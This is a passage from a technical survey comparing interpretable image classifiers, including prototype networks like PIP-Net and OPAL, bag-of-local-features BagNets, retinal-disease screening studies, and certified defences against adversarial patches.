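Most of ProtoPNet's successors still compare patches with prototypes and calculate class scores from the results, but each replaces part of the procedure. The changes usually make one part of the explanation easier to check and another harder.

### Sharing prototypes between classes

ProtoPNet gives each of the 200 bird species ten prototypes of its own, although many species have similar beaks or wings. ProtoPShare starts from a trained ProtoPNet and merges similar prototypes step by step, so that one prototype can serve several classes. This leaves fewer prototypes to inspect, but seems to reduce both accuracy and the consistency of the prototypes. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) lists an accuracy on CUB-200-2011 of 74.7% for ProtoPShare and 79.2% for ProtoPNet. It also lists the share of prototypes that consistently matched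 a single body part, which was 9.9% for ProtoPShare and 28.3% for ProtoPNet.

ProtoPool learns during training which classes share which prototypes. Each class has a few slots, and each slot starts with a probability for every prototype in a common pool. At first, random noise varies which prototypes are selected for each slot. As the noise shrinks, each slot settles on one prototype, and a loss term discourages assigning the same prototype to two slots in a class. ProtoPool keeps the projection step, so every prototype still comes from a training patch. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) trained a ProtoPool with just 205 prototypes for the 200 bird species.

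ProtoPool also changes the score by subtracting the average of a prototype's similarity map from its highest value, which favours prototypes that match only one place. A prototype of blue sky that scores 4 at all 49 positions gets 4 − 4 = 0. A head prototype that scores 4 at one position and 0.5 at the other 48 gets 4 − 0.57 = 3.43. The drawback is that a change elsewhere in the photograph can now alter the score by raising or lowering the average, and a box around the head doesn't show this.

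Sharing prototypes between classes did not work well for birds in Schlinge and colleagues' tests. ProtoPool had about one negative final weight for every two positive ones, so its decisions relied heavily on ruling out other species. Its prototypes also overlapped the background more than those of the other networks. Schlinge and colleagues point out that backgrounds are easy to share because many species appear in front of the same leaves or water.

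### Replacing the weighted sum

*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (2020) introduced ProtoTree, which replaces the final sum with a binary decision tree. Each decision point holds one prototype. The network finds the image patch closest to that prototype and turns the distance into a score between 0 and 1. The score is the share of the image's weight that goes down the "present" branch, and the rest goes down the "absent" branch. Each leaf holds a probability for every class. The network multiplies the shares along the path to each leaf and uses the products as weights to average the leaves' probabilities.

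A user normally looks only at the path with the most weight. A tree with a separate leaf for each of 200 species needs a path of at least eight decisions. If each of eight decisions sends 98% of the weight along the path, the leaf at the end receives 85% of the total, and the path explains most of the answer. If each sends 90%, the leaf receives only 43%, and most of the answer comes from leaves that the user doesn't see.

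A hard tree, which sends the whole image down one branch at each point, avoids this problem. Davoodi and colleagues report that ProtoTree's designers claim a trained tree can be made hard without losing accuracy. About eight comparisons then determine the answer, whereas guaranteeing ProtoPNet's answer for a bird took 239 scores on average.

ProtoTree requires the user to accept the absence of a feature as a reason, which Chen and colleagues had tried to avoid. One wrong decision near the top also rules out half the tree. Carretero and colleagues list ProtoTree's accuracy as 82.2% for birds, 58.9% for dog breeds and 17.5% for flowers. A plain ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent convolutional backbone, reached 95.6% on the flowers.

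PIP-Net keeps the weighted sum but removes the negative weights. With a ResNet-50 backbone, each position of its latent grid holds 2,048 numbers, and PIP-Net treats each number as the score of a different prototype. Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Interpretability*, describe the rest of the calculation:

1. A softmax at each position turns the 2,048 numbers into positive values that add up to 1. Training pushes one of them close to 1 and the rest close to 0.
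2. For each prototype, the network keeps the highest value anywhere in the grid.
3. Each class score is a weighted sum of these values, and most of the weights are zero.

If a photograph contains nothing that the network has learned to use, every class score stays near zero, and the network can abstain. The prototype values at each position must add up to 1 even if the patch shows only a wall, so abstaining works only if such patches activate prototypes that have no weight for any class. In Schlinge and colleagues' bird network, 858 of the 2,048 prototypes had weight for at least one class, and the other 1,190 had none.

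PIP-Net's training also encourages the network to match similar-looking patches, which ordinary training doesn't reward. The network receives two altered versions of the same patch, for instance with different colours, and a loss term rewards it for assigning both to the same prototype.

Non-negative weights make the sum easier to read, but they can hide the fact that a class won because another class's feature was missing. Suppose two species share a wing pattern and only the first has a stripe over the eye. The first species has a weight of 3 for the wing and 4 for the stripe, and the second has a weight of 5 for the wing. A bird with both features scores 7 for the first species and 5 for the second, so the first wins. A bird without the stripe scores 3 for the first and 5 for the second, so the second wins. The explanation for the second bird would show only its wing, although a stripe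 would have changed the result.

### Prototypes without a training patch

PIP-Net also drops projection, and this changes the explanation more than the new sum does. A projected ProtoPNet prototype matches its training patch exactly, and anyone with the network and the training photograph can check that the distance between them is zero. A PIP-Net prototype is a channel in the network's output, with no stored vector to compare with a patch. The user sees the ten training patches with the highest values in that channel. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) objects that such a prototype may not correspond to any training patch.

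A high score in PIP-Net is also weaker evidence of similarity than one in ProtoPNet, where two patches that each lie within 0.1 of a prototype can be at most 0.2 apart. PIP-Net has no such limit. Adding the same amount to all 2,048 numbers at a position doesn't change the softmax values, so two patches can both score 0.99 for a prototype while their feature vectors are far apart. A high score means that one channel was much stronger than the others at that position, but the patch may still be far from the ones displayed for the prototype.

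"This looks like that" therefore no longer describes PIP-Net's calculation. The ten patches are examples of what activates a channel, and a researcher could collect such examples for any channel of an ordinary network. Only the short sum that turns channel activations into class scores is still a built-in explanation.

Even with projection, a high score doesn't guarantee a visible resemblance, as Hoffmann and colleagues showed, so dropping projection loses less than it may seem. It also avoids a step that can lower accuracy. Still, projection is the only part of ProtoPNet that ties the stored example exactly to a real photograph, and later designs have replaced it in different ways.

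**OPAL** fixes the prototypes before training starts. Each bird species gets five, which makes 1,000 in all, and each prototype is simply one axis of a space with 1,000 dimensions. As in PIP-Net, a softmax at each position and a maximum over the grid produce one score per prototype. OPAL scales the list of scores to length 1 and calls the result z. It then measures the distance from z to a fixed point for each class, a, which has the value 1/√5 on the class's own five axes and zero elsewhere. Both have length 1, so

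‖z − a‖² = 2 − 2(z · a)

and the nearest class is the one whose five scores have the highest sum. A user can check the answer by adding five numbers for each class, with no learned weights to consult.

Carretero and colleagues prove that the axes are the only possible choice if prototypes have no negative entries and are all at right angles to each other. Everything the network learns is in the layers that produce the scores, not in the axes, so an OPAL prototype is a channel, as in PIP-Net. The rule also favours classes with evidence for all five prototypes. For the same amount of evidence, measured as the length of the class's part of z, the match with the class is weaker by a factor of √5 (about 2.2) when the evidence falls on a single prototype than when it is spread evenly over all five. This encourages the network to find five different parts. When Carretero and colleagues allowed ten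 prototypes per class, a few began to respond to the background.

**ProtoQuant** leaves a pretrained backbone unchanged and learns a codebook of about ten vectors, or codes, per class. It assigns each training patch to the code most similar in direction, then moves each code to reduce its squared distance to the patches assigned to it. That distance is smallest when the code is the average of those patches. Janusz and colleagues call the codes grounded in the training data. The codes lie among real feature vectors, but an average is usually not identical to any patch, and if the patches show different parts, such as a beak and a claw, their average would resemble neither.

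Such mixtures seem to be common. Purity is the share of the ten best-matching patches that show the same labelled body part. It was only 47% for a typical code, about the same as ProtoPNet's 46%. PIP-Net reached 93% with its original grid of 28 by 28 positions, but only 34% when Janusz and colleagues gave it a 7 by 7 grid and froze most of its backbone. Its clear prototypes therefore depend on more than the new decision rule.

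**Engram Memory Network** (Kim and Ha, 2026) again uses real examples, but they are whole images. It stores 2,000 randomly chosen training images with their labels. The network compares a new image with all the stored images and assigns them activations that add up to 1. It uses these activations to mix the stored labels into a class vector, repeats the process 24 times, and classifies the image from the final vector. The user sees the three stored images with the highest activations.

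The new image can affect the class only through these activations, so the stored images do determine the answer. However, the three images displayed may not be the ones that contributed most. In Kim and Ha's equations, the class vector builds up over all 24 rounds, but the three images are chosen using activations calculated after its last update. Whole images also can't show which part of the new image mattered.

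### The similarity function and the backbone

TesNet changes how the network compares a patch with a prototype. It keeps the prototypes of a class at right angles to one another and, as Sacha and colleagues describe it, projects each patch's feature vector onto each prototype. For prototypes (1, 0) and (0, 1), the vector (3, 1) scores 3 and 1. Raising the vector's first number to 4 raises the first score by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. The same change to the vector always changes a given prototype's score by the same amount, whereas in ProtoPNet the amount depends on how close the match already is.

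However, an exact match no longer gets the highest possible score. The first prototype is (1, 0), and an identical vector scores 1 on it, while (6, 0) scores 6. The score measures how much of a feature is present more than how closely two patches resemble each other. Scaling all vectors to the same length, as cosine similarity does, removes this problem. On Carretero and colleagues' list, TesNet is the most accurate prototype network for cars, at 92.6%, but it reaches only 83.4% on flowers.

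ProtoViT, which uses a vision transformer backbone, splits each prototype into as many as four small pieces and discards those that don't help. Elhadri and colleagues list it as an answer to the complaint that a prototype of fixed size and shape can be ambiguous. Four small boxes can follow the shape of a long wing, while a single rectangle would also include the sky around it. But a transformer mixes information between all parts of the image, so the vector behind a small box may depend on pixels far outside it, and the design can't guarantee the precision that the boxes suggest.

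### Showing several patches and splitting mixed prototypes

ProtoConcepts shows several training patches for each prototype, which makes it easier to tell whether colour or shape matters. If all the patches show red feet of various shapes, colour is more likely to be what matters. Elhadri and colleagues object that the user still has to guess what the patches have in common. The patches also can't reveal a cause that is invisible to the user, such as compression.

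Viewing several patches for a prototype can also reveal that it responds to two different things, such as heads and wings. YoursProtoP, by Michalski and colleagues, lets the user split such a prototype in PIP-Net. The user sorts the patches into two groups, and the program copies the filter that produces the prototype's channel. It then trains one copy to respond to each group, with the rest of the network frozen, and afterward adjusts the class weights of both copies. Unlike relabeling a prototype, splitting it therefore changes the classifier as well as the display.

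In a user study, 54 people each examined ten prototypes that a program had flagged as mixed. They judged 91.7% of the bird prototypes, 86.1% of the car prototypes and 70.6% of the pet prototypes to be inconsistent. After the splits, they rated 80% to 88% of the new prototypes as more consistent. These ratings may be too high because participants were judging the results of their own sorting. For pets, two users agreed on how to sort the patches only half the time, so a split that helps one user may not help another.

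The program split ten flagged bird prototypes without users' help. Their purity rose from 84% to 90%, and accuracy stayed at 84.3%. Michalski and colleagues use the 84% as PIP-Net's overall purity when they compare it with other networks, but elsewhere they give its overall purity as 92%. On FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds, accuracy fell as they split more prototypes. They did not test whether the displayed patches contain the pixels that affect the score.

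### What the recent comparisons measure

Schlinge and colleagues ran the widest recent comparison, with 22 measures and four datasets. All the networks had a ResNet-50 backbone and a 7 by 7 grid. The table gives some results for cropped birds and for cars. A prototype counts as active if its score is more than a tenth of the highest score in the photograph.

| Network | Accuracy, birds (%) | Prototypes in use, birds | Active per bird photograph | Accuracy, cars (%) |
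|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2 | 2,000 | 1,348 | 82.6 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3 | 205 | 168 | 83.3 |
| PIP-Net | 74.0 | 858 | 68 | 85.8 |

Schlinge and colleagues conclude that PIP-Net is the most interpretable of the three, partly because so few of its prototypes are active. That count may reflect PIP-Net's grid of 49 positions more than its explanations. The softmax usually gives each position one strong prototype, which would produce a similar count for any photograph. The count was between 68 and 71 on all four datasets, even though one had 200 classes and another had ten. On the dataset with ten classes, ProtoPNet had 16 active prototypes and ProtoPool had 3.

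The accuracies are also lower than the published ones, by about 8% for PIP-Net and 5% to 10% for the others. Schlinge and colleagues expected this because they changed the training and reduced PIP-Net's grid from 28 by 28. Their results compare the designs under shared conditions, so they don't show how well each design can perform at its best.

They also tested faithfulness, though only on birds. They used Prototypical Relevance Propagation to find the region behind each match, added random noise to the pixels outside it, and measured how much the scores and maps changed. PIP-Net's changed least, then ProtoPNet's, then ProtoPool's. But PIP-Net is trained to ignore small alterations of this kind, and in a separate test it was also the most stable when noise covered the whole image. A network that ignores noise everywhere will do well wherever its boxes are, so the test can't show that PIP-Net's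 are in the right place.

Janusz and colleagues used Sacha and colleagues' stronger test, which searches for the most damaging change outside the box. The table gives the same measures as before, again for birds. DeiT-Small is a vision transformer, and InfoDisent is another prototype network with a frozen backbone and no projection.

| Network | Location change (%) | Fall in score (%) | Rank change | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
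|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoQuant, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 11.7 | 6.8 | 0.3 | 87.9 | 86.2 |
| ProtoQuant, DeiT-Small | 20.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| ProtoViT | 21.7 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 85.4 | 82.8 |
| InfoDisent, transformer | 0.4 | 0.1 | 13.7 | 83.7 | 67.2 |

ProtoQuant's small loss of accuracy is good evidence that the background has little influence on its answers. The tiny fall in its score is weaker evidence, because InfoDisent's score fell just as little while its accuracy dropped by 16.5 points. InfoDisent's scores must be so close together that a tiny change can reorder them.

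ProtoQuant's scores may have the same problem. Its printed formula multiplies each similarity by 0.1 before the softmax. If that is correct, no code could score more than 22% above another at the same position, so every fall in score would be small. But the formula may be a misprint, because the text describes the 0.1 as if the network divided by it. The box also moved by about a fifth with DeiT-Small, which Janusz and colleagues attribute to how current methods draw it.

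ProtoQuant also needs further training to give short explanations without losing much accuracy. With a ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone, its accuracy fell from 87.8% with the full codebook of 3,000 codes to 67.2% with only the ten most important codes per class. Further training with ten codes per class raised it to 86.1%. On ImageNet, where few prototype networks have worked, ProtoQuant reached 77.9% with ResNet-50, three percentage points below the plain network.

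Carretero and colleagues describe the patch that OPAL displays as the exact evidence for a score, but they report no test that changes the pixels outside it. They report accuracy, consistency and stability. They find the patch by scaling the best grid position up to the size of the photograph, a step that Carmichael and colleagues and Wolf and colleagues showed to be unreliable. In Carretero and colleagues' comparison, OPAL ranks second in both consistency (50.5) and stability (75.9). LucidPPN, which uses a separate model to find the parts, has the highest consistency (71.2), and PIP-Net has the highest stability (89.7).

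OPAL reached 85.6% accuracy on birds, and Carretero and colleagues stress that it beat a plain ConvNeXt-Tiny, which reached 84.2%. Janusz and colleagues got 88.4% from the same plain backbone with different training, so OPAL's advantage may come from a weak baseline. Carretero and colleagues also compare OPAL with other networks that use different backbones. For example, their 79.2% for ProtoPNet is the figure Chen and colleagues published for ResNet-34.

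Kim and Ha report Engram Memory Network's accuracy and three measures of how well the retrieved images fit the new image, including visual similarity computed by a program. They did not test faithfulness or people's reactions. A simple deletion test would remove the three displayed images from the memory and check whether the answer changes.

The most striking result comes from a network trained on 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100, such as trees. The first image it retrieved belonged to the same finer class as the input image, such as oaks, 39.9% of the time, about twice as often as with the best rival. CIFAR-100 has 100 of these finer classes. The accuracy results are harder to trust. Engram Memory Network had the highest average over five datasets, but it led ProtoViT by only 0.08 points. On birds it reached 68.7%, while ProtoPNet got 22.4%, far below every other published figure for that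 network.

These papers are hard to compare because each uses a different combination of measures, backbones and training. In their survey, Elhadri and colleagues also found that there is no standard way to judge the explanations, and that researchers rarely test them with experts on real tasks because of the cost. They also note that training the same network again can produce different prototypes, so the results of even a careful test on one trained network may not hold for the next.

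The number of papers in Elhadri and colleagues' survey rose until 2023 and fell in 2024 and 2025. They suggest that the difficulty of the open problems may have slowed research. They also give less worrying reasons for the fall: four of the five surveys they counted appeared in 2023, and their search covered only selected venues and papers that cite ProtoPNet. They ran the search in January 2026, before ProtoQuant, OPAL and Engram Memory Network appeared.

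## How bag-of-local-features models add up evidence

A BagNet, like PixPNet, computes each score from a small square of the image. It has no prototypes and averages the scores to get the logit. The idea of judging an image by its small pieces, without regard to how they fit together, is older than deep learning.

### Bags of visual words

A program can sort documents by topic from word counts, ignoring the order of the words. In the early 2000s, computer vision researchers began to treat images the same way. Their programs picked out small patches and described each one with a list of numbers. SIFT, a common method, used 128 numbers that changed little when the patch was rotated or the light changed. The programs then grouped the descriptions from many training images into clusters and treated each cluster as a "visual word". Each image became a list of counts, one for each visual word, and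 a classifier learned to predict the class from the counts.

The result is easy to explain if the classifier is linear. Suppose each wheel adds 2 to the logit for "bicycle" and each saddle adds 1. A photograph of a bicycle with two wheels and a saddle scores 5. A picture of five loose wheels scores 10, because each wheel adds 2 whatever else is in the picture.

Such models and their extensions were the most successful approach to large-scale object recognition before deep learning. On ImageNet they reached a top-5 accuracy of up to 75%, which is the share of images for which the correct class was among the five highest-scoring classes.

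### A network limited to small patches

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) kept the simple sum but let a neural network learn the features. They started from ResNet-50 and replaced most of its 3 by 3 filters with 1 by 1 filters, which combine the numbers at a single position and so do not widen the receptive field. They built three versions, BagNet-9, BagNet-17 and BagNet-33, named after the width of their receptive fields in pixels. An ordinary ResNet-50 has a receptive field 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the photograph, according to *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020).

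A BagNet classifies an image in three steps:

1. It computes a feature vector of 2,048 numbers for each patch. The patches overlap, because each starts only 8 pixels from the last.
2. A linear classifier turns each vector into one score per class.
3. The network averages each class's patch scores to get the logit.

The patch scores for one class, laid out in their positions, form the heat map that the user sees. ResNet-50 does the last two steps in the opposite order, averaging the features first and then applying the classifier. Djoumessi, Ilanchezian and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Activations for Interpretable Disease Grading*, write out why the order makes no difference. Let F(p, d) be feature number d of patch p, let w(d, c) be the weight of that feature for class c, and let P be the number of patches. Then:

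logit(c) = Σ_d w(d, c) · (1/P) Σ_p F(p, d) = (1/P) Σ_p [Σ_d w(d, c) · F(p, d)]

The expression in square brackets is the score of patch p for class c. Each patch contributes its score divided by P, so the heat map satisfies completeness exactly. If the classifier also adds a constant for each class, the equation still holds when that constant is added to every patch score.

The logits of an ordinary ResNet-50 also split exactly into 49 scores by the same algebra, but each score can depend on every pixel. In BagNet-33, each score depends only on the pixels in its own 33-by-33 patch. This locality, together with the exact split, makes the heat map exact at patch level.

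Suppose an image has only four patches, with scores of 6, 2, −1 and 1 for the class "bicycle". The logit is their average, 8/4 = 2. Setting only the first score to zero lowers the logit by 1.5, to 0.5. Setting only the last score to zero lowers it by 0.25. Setting both to zero lowers it by 1.75, the sum of the separate reductions.

Brendel and Bethge state this additivity for changes to the pixels. Let ℓ(x) be a logit for image x, and let δ₁, …, δₙ be changes to separate parts of the image. For a BagNet with patches q pixels wide,

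ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + δ₁ + … + δₙ) = Σᵢ [ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + δᵢ)]

as long as the changes are more than q pixels apart. No patch can then contain pixels from two of the changes, so each patch score responds to one change at most. If the changes are closer together, some patches contain both, and the network can combine them in any way.

Patch scores average to a class's logit but not to its probability, which also depends on the other classes. A map for one class also doesn't show why that class beat another; that requires the difference between the two classes' maps. Suppose "motorcycle" has patch scores of 1, 3, 1 and 1, for a logit of 1.5. Subtracting them from the bicycle scores gives 5, −1, −2 and 0, which average to the bicycle's lead of 0.5. The second patch is evidence for a bicycle on the bicycle map, but it favours the motorcycle in the comparison.

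### Accuracy, and a fish recognised by fingers

BagNet-33 reached a top-5 accuracy of 87.6% on ImageNet. BagNet-17 reached 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular in 2012. A model can therefore sort most photographs into 1,000 classes using small patches, even if it ignores how the patches are arranged.

Top-5 accuracy understates how much accuracy BagNets lose. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) report that BagNet-33 ranks the correct class first for 61.3% of images, BagNet-17 for 55.1% and BagNet-9 for 41.4%. An ordinary ResNet-50 can exceed 80% with modern training. BagNets are also slower, because they shrink the grid less and so process more positions. Brendel and Bethge's BagNets classified 155 images a second, compared with 570 for ResNet-50.

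Brendel and Bethge collected the highest-scoring patches for each class to find out what the network had learned. Many of the top patches for the tench, a large fish, showed fingers against a greenish background, because anglers in the training photographs hold the fish up. The network recognised book jackets mainly by their lettering, and so confused them with websites and printed T-shirts. It mistook a photograph of a cleaver for a Granny Smith apple because the edges of some green cucumber pieces in the photograph looked like an apple.

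A developer could use these findings to predict that the network will miss a tench in the water. But "fingers" is a person's description of the patches. The heat map doesn't show whether the score depends on the shape of the fingers or only on skin colour next to green.

The exact size of the patch scores, shown by the strength of the colours on the map, also matters fairly little for accuracy. Brendel and Bethge replaced every patch score above a threshold with 1 and every other score with 0. With a well-chosen threshold, top-5 accuracy stayed within 3 to 4 percentage points of the original, so for most images it was enough to count the patches in favour of each class.

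### Whether ordinary networks work the same way

Brendel and Bethge also claimed in 2019, and supported with several experiments, that many networks trained on ImageNet follow "at least in part a similar bag-of-feature strategy". If this were true of a network, a BagNet's map could roughly explain that network.

One test used a program that scrambles photographs, keeping the local texture but destroying the overall shape. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled images hard to recognise. The program preserves statistics of VGG-16's own features, which favours that network, and it does not work for ResNets or DenseNets.

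To test whether evidence from different parts of an image adds up, Brendel and Bethge divided each image into squares and masked every second square in every second row with its average colour. They compared the fall in the logit from masking all these squares together with the sum of the falls from masking each one alone. For a BagNet the two are equal. For VGG-16 they were closely correlated once the squares were more than about 30 pixels wide, while deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions between distant parts. Correlation is a lenient measure of additivity, because it would be perfect even if the joint fall were always half the sum.

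Brendel and Bethge used BagNet heat maps to choose which parts of an image to hide from other networks. They also applied two post-hoc methods, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, directly to the network under test. The table gives the average probability that each network still assigned to its leading class after they masked the 100 highest-ranked squares of 8 by 8 pixels, about 13% of the image. A lower number means that the masked squares mattered more to the network.

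| Network tested | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT | BagNet-9 | BagNet-17 | BagNet-33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.250 | 0.162 | 0.158 | 0.151 | 0.193 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.492 | 0.379 | 0.281 | 0.263 | 0.291 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.580 | 0.479 | 0.394 | 0.371 | 0.393 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.515 | 0.423 | 0.339 | 0.326 | 0.359 |

The BagNet maps beat the post-hoc methods in nearly every case, even though they came from a different network. The networks evidently depend on many of the same regions, but they may not use them in the same way. Similarity between networks is also not the only thing that affects the test results. BagNet-33's logits correlated more strongly with VGG-16's than BagNet-9's did (0.88 against 0.70), but its map was worse at identifying the regions VGG-16 depends on. Smaller patches probably did better because they locate the important regions more precisely.

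Later evidence supports the claim for some older networks but not for the best recent ones. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues cut photographs into tiles and shuffled them. A ResNet-50 with standard training kept 83% of its accuracy when the tiles were about 75 pixels wide (a 3 by 3 grid), but only 28% when they were about 37 pixels wide (a 6 by 6 grid). It therefore seems to need structure larger than a BagNet-33 patch, though the false edges created by shuffling may also lower its accuracy. On the 6 by 6 grid, a ResNet-50 with modern training kept 62% and people kept 76%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mostly on local shape, whereas Brendel and Bethge had emphasised texture as well.

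The modern networks' tolerance of shuffling shows only that they can manage without the layout. They may still use it when it is there, so the tolerance doesn't establish that they work like bags of features. Doshi and colleagues designed a test that no one can pass without using the layout. They generated pairs of pictures in which the same 16 square pieces form, for instance, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. A network scores a point only if it recognises both, which would happen by chance in about 1% of pairs.

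| Network | Pairs recognised (%) |
|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 2.8 |
| BagNet-17 | 1.4 |
| BagNet-33 | 5.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 16.7 |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labels | 23.6 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | 61.1 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 77.8 |

The last three are vision transformers. DINOv2 learned from images without labels, SigLIP from images paired with text, and the third from labelled images. SigLIP and the third have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet (75.0% and 76.4%), so ordinary accuracy doesn't show whether a network uses the arrangement of parts. When Doshi and colleagues stopped distant patches from exchanging information in DINOv2's middle layers, the score dropped sharply, but it hardly changed when they blocked exchange between neighbouring patches instead. A BagNet map would be a poor explanation of a network that depends on exchange between distant patches.

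### What the heat map does not explain

Brendel and Bethge use "interpretability" only for how evidence from the patches adds up to a decision. A deep non-linear network still computes each patch's score from its pixels, so the map shows how much a patch counted for "tench" but not why. As in ProtoPNet, a user can inspect the final sum but not the features behind it.

The map also doesn't show which pixels within a patch mattered, because each BagNet-33 patch has 1,089 pixels and a single score covers them all. Dividing the score equally among the pixels would preserve completeness but violate the dummy axiom, because pixels with no effect would get a share. A better division requires a post-hoc method and brings the problems of such methods.

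Overlap between patches blurs the map further. With patches 33 pixels wide and 8 pixels apart, each pixel away from the image's edge belongs to between 16 and 25 patches. If one dark pixel were enough to raise the score of any patch that contained it, at least 16 neighbouring scores would rise, and the enlarged map would show a blob about 32 pixels wide. The blur is limited, however, because a BagNet-33 score depends only on pixels within 16 pixels of the patch's centre, horizontally and vertically.

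Even an exact map can be hard for people to use, as Kim and colleagues found in their user study of BagNet.

### Finding small lesions in the eye

Patch scores suit tasks where the evidence is small and scattered. Diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, begins with tiny lesions on the retina. In a 2023 paper, Djoumessi and colleagues trained BagNets with 33-pixel patches to detect the disease in photographs of the eye.

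On retinal images, a standard BagNet produced cluttered maps, with positive and negative scores all over the retina. To reduce the clutter, a modified version adds a penalty to the training loss, equal to a constant λ times the sum of the absolute values of all patch scores. This pushes each score towards zero unless it helps the classification enough to outweigh the penalty. Because the penalty changes the classifier itself, the cleaner map still accounts exactly for the logit.

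The first task was to decide whether the disease was advanced enough to refer the patient to a specialist. The last column gives the share of positive-scoring patches that contained a lesion, measured on 15 images that an ophthalmologist had marked.

| Network | Accuracy (%) | Share of diseased eyes detected (%) | Patches with a lesion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.2 | 81.0 | not tested |
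| BagNet without penalty | 93.6 | 77.9 | 21.9 |
| Sparse BagNet | 92.8 | 75.0 | 79.1 |

The penalty made the map far more useful and lowered accuracy only slightly, but the network missed more diseased eyes. The third column doesn't measure faithfulness, because both BagNet maps are exact. Without the penalty, the network did use patches of healthy tissue as evidence of disease.

The sparse BagNet did worse at grading the disease from 0 to 4. It never recognised grade 3, and labelled 95% of those cases grade 2. Djoumessi and colleagues suggest that the architecture is unsuited to the larger lesions of severe disease. Patch size alone can't be the reason, since the BagNet without the penalty agreed with the reference grades as well as ResNet-50 did. The penalty is a likely cause, because a large lesion covers many patches and the penalty adds up over their scores.

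In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a sparse BagNet on the harder task of detecting even mild disease. Its accuracy was 90.6%, compared with 91.4% for ResNet-50. Its accuracy ranged from 77.3% to 97.3% on ten datasets from other sources. At least 94% of the regions it highlighted in its own test images contained a lesion, compared with 65.6% for guided backpropagation applied to ResNet-50.

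Six ophthalmologists judged 60 images in each of three conditions. The researchers chose the images so that the network classified exactly 75% of them correctly.

| Help given | Accuracy, all images (%) | Accuracy, mild disease (%) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1 | 48.3 | 15.2 |
| The network's answer and confidence | 75.8 | 61.7 | 15.9 |
| The same, with boxes around suspicious patches | 78.6 | 73.3 | 11.7 |

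Most of the gain in accuracy came from the network's answer. The boxes clearly saved time, but their additional effect on accuracy was not statistically significant, even for mild disease (p = 0.13). Three of the six ophthalmologists were authors of the paper. No one saw boxes from a post-hoc method, so the study can't show whether the doctors benefited because the explanation was exact or just because it pointed to lesions.

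Other researchers have combined BagNets with different designs. *This actually looks like that* (2024) uses a BagNet as the backbone of a prototype network that detects deposits under the retina. Each match depends only on a patch 33 pixels wide, so a box of that size can contain everything that caused the match. *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Disease Detection* (2025) adds attention to a BagNet to capture relations between distant parts of the retina. This may help with larger patterns of disease, but attention mixes information between positions, so a score may no longer depend on only one patch.

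### Defending against adversarial patches

An adversarial patch is a small pattern, such as a printed sticker, that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. The attacker can choose any pixels for it and place it anywhere in the image. In the *PatchGuard* experiments by Xiang and colleagues, ResNet-50 misclassified 99.9% of ImageNet photographs when a patch covered 3% of the image. One reason is that almost every feature vector in ResNet-50 can depend on the patch.

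A small receptive field limits the damage. If the patch is p pixels wide, the receptive field r pixels wide and the step between neighbouring fields s pixels, the patch can affect a square of at most

w = ⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉

positions on a side, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A patch that covers 2% of a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is about 32 pixels wide. In BagNet-17, with steps of 8 pixels, it can affect at most 6 by 6 positions, about 5% of the grid.

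This limit is not enough by itself, because a single extreme score can dominate an average. In the example with four patches, an attacker who controls one patch can give a rival class a score of 100 there, which adds 25 to the rival's logit. PatchGuard therefore replaces the average. For each class, it sets negative scores to zero, deletes the w by w window of positions with the highest total and adds up the remaining scores.

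The attacker now gains nothing from extreme scores. PatchGuard deletes the window with the highest total for the rival class. If that is the attacked window, all the evidence the attacker added is removed. If it is another window, the deletion removes at least as much evidence as the attacker added. The rival class's final total can therefore never exceed the evidence for it outside the attacked window.

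Suppose each window covers one patch. After PatchGuard sets the negative score to zero, the bicycle's scores are 6, 2, 0 and 1. In the worst case, the attacker removes the 6 and PatchGuard then deletes the 2, leaving a total of 1. If each rival's positive scores add up to less than 1, no sticker of that size can change the answer. A drawback of the defence is that it discards the strongest evidence even when there is no attack.

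With BagNet-17 and an adversarial patch covering 2% of the image, PatchGuard classified 54.6% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly and could prove that its answer was safe from the attack for 26.0%. An earlier defence, which only limited the size of BagNet's scores, achieved 49.5% and 7.1%. PatchGuard's proofs depend on the same guarantee as the heat map, that pixels outside a region cannot affect that region's score.

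Later defences have overtaken BagNet. PatchCleanser covers parts of the image with masks and checks whether the predictions agree. It can use any accurate network and loses only about 1% accuracy on ImageNet, but many such defences need 10 to 100 times as much computation as an undefended network. *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) combined the two approaches by applying the masks to features with small receptive fields. It replaced BagNet with a vision transformer that exchanges information only within small groups of patches. Its fastest versions ran about as fast as an undefended transformer and raised provable accuracy by more than 18 points over earlier fast defences. *MRCert* (2026) still uses this transformer as its base model, so small receptive fields remain in use even though PatchGuard is now an older baseline.

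## How B-cos networks reduce to one linear map per image

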